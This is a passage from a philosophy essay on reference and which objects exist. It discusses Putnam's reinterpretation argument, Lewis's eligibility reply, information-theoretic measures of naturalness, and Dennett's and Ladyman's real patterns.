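Hilary Putnam raised a more radical doubt about whether anything connects words to particular things. In a world that contains only a cup, a table and a red rose, with the cup standing on the table, we could reinterpret the names so that "cup" refers to the table, "table" to the rose and "rose" to the cup. "Red" would then apply only to the cup, and "stands on" only to the table and the rose, in that order. "The cup stands on the table" and "the rose is red" would still be true, and every false sentence would still be false. With ten things, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the names, and for each one we could reinterpret the other words so that the same sentences stay true.

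Lewis (1984) reports in *Putnam's Paradox* that Putnam concluded that a theory which passed every possible test could not turn out to be false. Some assignment of referents would make it true, and nothing would make a different assignment the right one. The only exceptions are theories that contradict themselves and worlds with too few things in them.

Putnam said that any proposed constraint on reference is just more theory, so its words can be reinterpreted too. If you reply that causation links "cup" to cups, he can reinterpret "causation" along with every other word. He can do the same with "boundary" and "leakage" if you propose that words refer to things with small Markov boundaries or low leakage.

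Lewis answers that Putnam confuses a constraint with a description of it. The constraint is that the referents really have the right causal connections, or really leak little information, not that a sentence saying so comes out true on some interpretation. He concedes that Putnam can keep asking how the words of each answer got their meaning, and that whoever answers can't win a debate under those rules, but an answer can be correct without winning the debate.

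This reply shows that a constraint could fix reference without our first interpreting a description of it, but not which constraint does. Lewis is confident that there must be one because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible, and a reader who doesn't find it incredible has less reason to agree.

Lewis's own proposal, adapted from G. H. Merrill, is that some things are more eligible than others to be what words refer to. Most possible collections are gerrymandered, but a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature. His example of a poor candidate is a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Eligibility comes in degrees, and Lewis points out that he can refer even to this object. But when we interpret a language, we should prefer referents that are eligible overall, and balance this against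 making what its speakers say true.

Lewis measures a thing's eligibility by the length of the chain of definitions needed to reach it from the basic properties in physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the chain, the less eligible the thing. Cats and puddles need long chains, but he thinks thoroughly miscellaneous collections need far longer ones.

Eligibility doesn't solve every case in this section. Lewis says it doesn't help with Tibbles's loose hairs, because the natural boundary there is gradual. He also thinks Quine's rabbit stages, undetached parts and rabbit fusion are only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. J. R. G. Williams (2005) argues that the proposal is independently well motivated but severely limited. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Lewis meant naturalness to affect which sentences are true, and disputes the common reading that each word must have a natural referent.

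### Measuring eligibility in bits

An information-theoretic measure of eligibility could improve on Lewis's, which uses the length of definitions. A sphere of matter one metre across is much easier to define in physical terms than a cat, so Lewis's measure seems to make the sphere more eligible. Causal cohesion more sensibly favours the cat, because pushing the cat's shoulder moves the rest of the cat, whereas pushing one part of a sphere of air, grass and half a bench leaves most of it behind. Cohesion also explains what is wrong with the coffee, ink, sparrow and shoe.

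Measuring everything in bits would also make it easier to balance eligibility against truth. Lewis says that it is vague how much of one should be given up for the other. Suppose one interpretation makes 100 ordinary sentences all true but takes 500 bits to specify, because it uses gerrymandered referents. Another takes 60 bits and makes two of the sentences false. Specifying how many are false takes about 7 bits, and specifying which two takes log₂(4,950) ≈ 12 bits. The second interpretation therefore takes about 79 bits in total and is clearly preferred. Nobody has to accept this way of weighing eligibility against truth, but it is less arbitrary than relying on intuition.

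The measure would still depend on choices that earlier criteria also needed, such as the low-level variables, what counts as far away, and a language for measuring complexity. It is also limited as an account of reference, because mutual information stays the same if you relabel a variable's values. "There is a rabbit here" and "there is no rabbit here" carry the same information about everything else, but they have opposite meanings. Telling them apart requires knowing when people assert them and whether those people are usually trying to tell the truth.

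The measure also can't establish that speakers refer to whatever scores best. We have some reason to expect them to, since a word for something that stays together and helps people predict what will happen is more useful than a word for the coffee and the sparrow taken together. But this is only a tendency, and the clay shows that a high score doesn't always match ordinary usage.

### Objects as compressible patterns

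Lewis took it for granted that both good and bad candidates exist, and ranked them as referents. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks instead when a pattern is real. His example is a frame of 900 dots that show five black bars on a white background, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions often takes fewer. If 1% of the dots are changed, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 70 bits. If 25% are changed, it takes about 725, and at 50% there is no saving. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

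Dennett applies this to the Game of Life. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a complete snapshot takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only a glider, its position, direction and current shape take about 17 bits, and from these you can predict where it will be until it reaches the edge. On a busier grid, the prediction can fail because stray cells can break the glider. He thinks this risk is worth taking, since the alternative is to calculate every cell.

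This resembles Beck and Ramstead's use of parsimony to choose between moving blankets, but Dennett doesn't expect a unique winner. Suppose Jones describes a frame with a simple pattern that takes 20 bits and gets 25% of the dots wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that takes 491 bits and gets 5% wrong. Once they have listed their exceptions, both descriptions come to about 745 bits. In Dennett's version, Jones and Brown bet on what comes next, and both can get rich. He concludes that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real and the choice between them is up to the observer. The two partitions of Newton's cradle may be an example.

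In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross developed Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. Ladyman summarises it in *Patterns All The Way Up* as "to be is to be a real pattern". By a real pattern he means something that is indispensable to generalisations that predict and explain what happens, including in new cases. On this view, electrons and galaxies are also real patterns, and there is no need for a lowest level that is more real than the others.

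Existence then becomes relative to scale. A gas has a pressure and a temperature that obey simple laws, but a few particles in a vast container don't behave like a gas. There is no ordinary matter at very high temperatures. A flower is a real pattern over days and centimetres, but you wouldn't find it by examining a cubic nanometre for a microsecond. The world still determines which patterns hold at each scale, so flowers aren't subjective. But you have to specify a scale before asking which objects there are, and the gesture in the garden task does this only roughly.

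Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life is a misleading model, because its cells are a privileged lowest level and its gliders show up in only one kind of data. You can detect real objects in several independent ways, as when you see a cup, lift it and hear it hit the floor. Requiring several kinds of evidence is similar to requiring redundancy, but stricter, because a million photons would all count as one kind. It still doesn't select only solid bodies, since you can find the edge of a shadow with a thermometer as well as with your eyes.

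McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no test can separate real patterns from the rest. You can split any data into a pattern plus a remainder in infinitely many ways, and scientists often accept several of them. For instance, the same sea level measurements contain three patterns: sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates, about 150 metres higher near Iceland than near Sri Lanka because of uneven gravity, and 0.2 metres higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are.

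The sea-level example is good evidence that one set of data can contain many real patterns. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion, because each of these patterns makes the measurements easier to describe or predict, and an arbitrary one generally wouldn't. If you subtract a random string of digits from the data, you have to specify both the string and a remainder that is just as irregular as the original data. McAllister doesn't think economy of description is a sufficient test of reality, but it at least distinguishes the tides from the random string.

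### Too many objects or too few

The view that only real patterns exist falls between permissive and eliminative views of ordinary objects. On the most permissive view, any things compose a further thing, so the coffee, ink, sparrow and shoe do too. On eliminative views, there are no cups, only particles arranged like a cup. Van Inwagen's view is partly eliminative, since he accepts living things but not cups. If only real patterns exist, then cups and flowers exist, but the object made of the coffee, ink, sparrow and shoe presumably doesn't, because treating the four as one object doesn't help anyone predict anything they couldn't predict from the four separately.

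The criteria can be useful on any of these views. Someone with a permissive view can use them to explain why people talk about cups and ignore most other objects that exist. An eliminativist needs to say which arrangements of particles count as cup-like, and cohesion or low leakage could be part of the answer. The garden program returns the same list of particles whichever view is right.

The views differ more over the flower's loose cells. Semantic indecision requires all 1,048,576 candidates to exist, because speakers are supposed to be undecided between them. Lewis notes that anyone who denies that the candidates exist will need vague objects instead. Van Inwagen is in that position, since he believes in one living flower but not in a million slightly different collections of its cells. A defender of real patterns faces the same difficulty. The candidates all compress the data about equally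 well, so either they are all real or the pattern has no exact edge.
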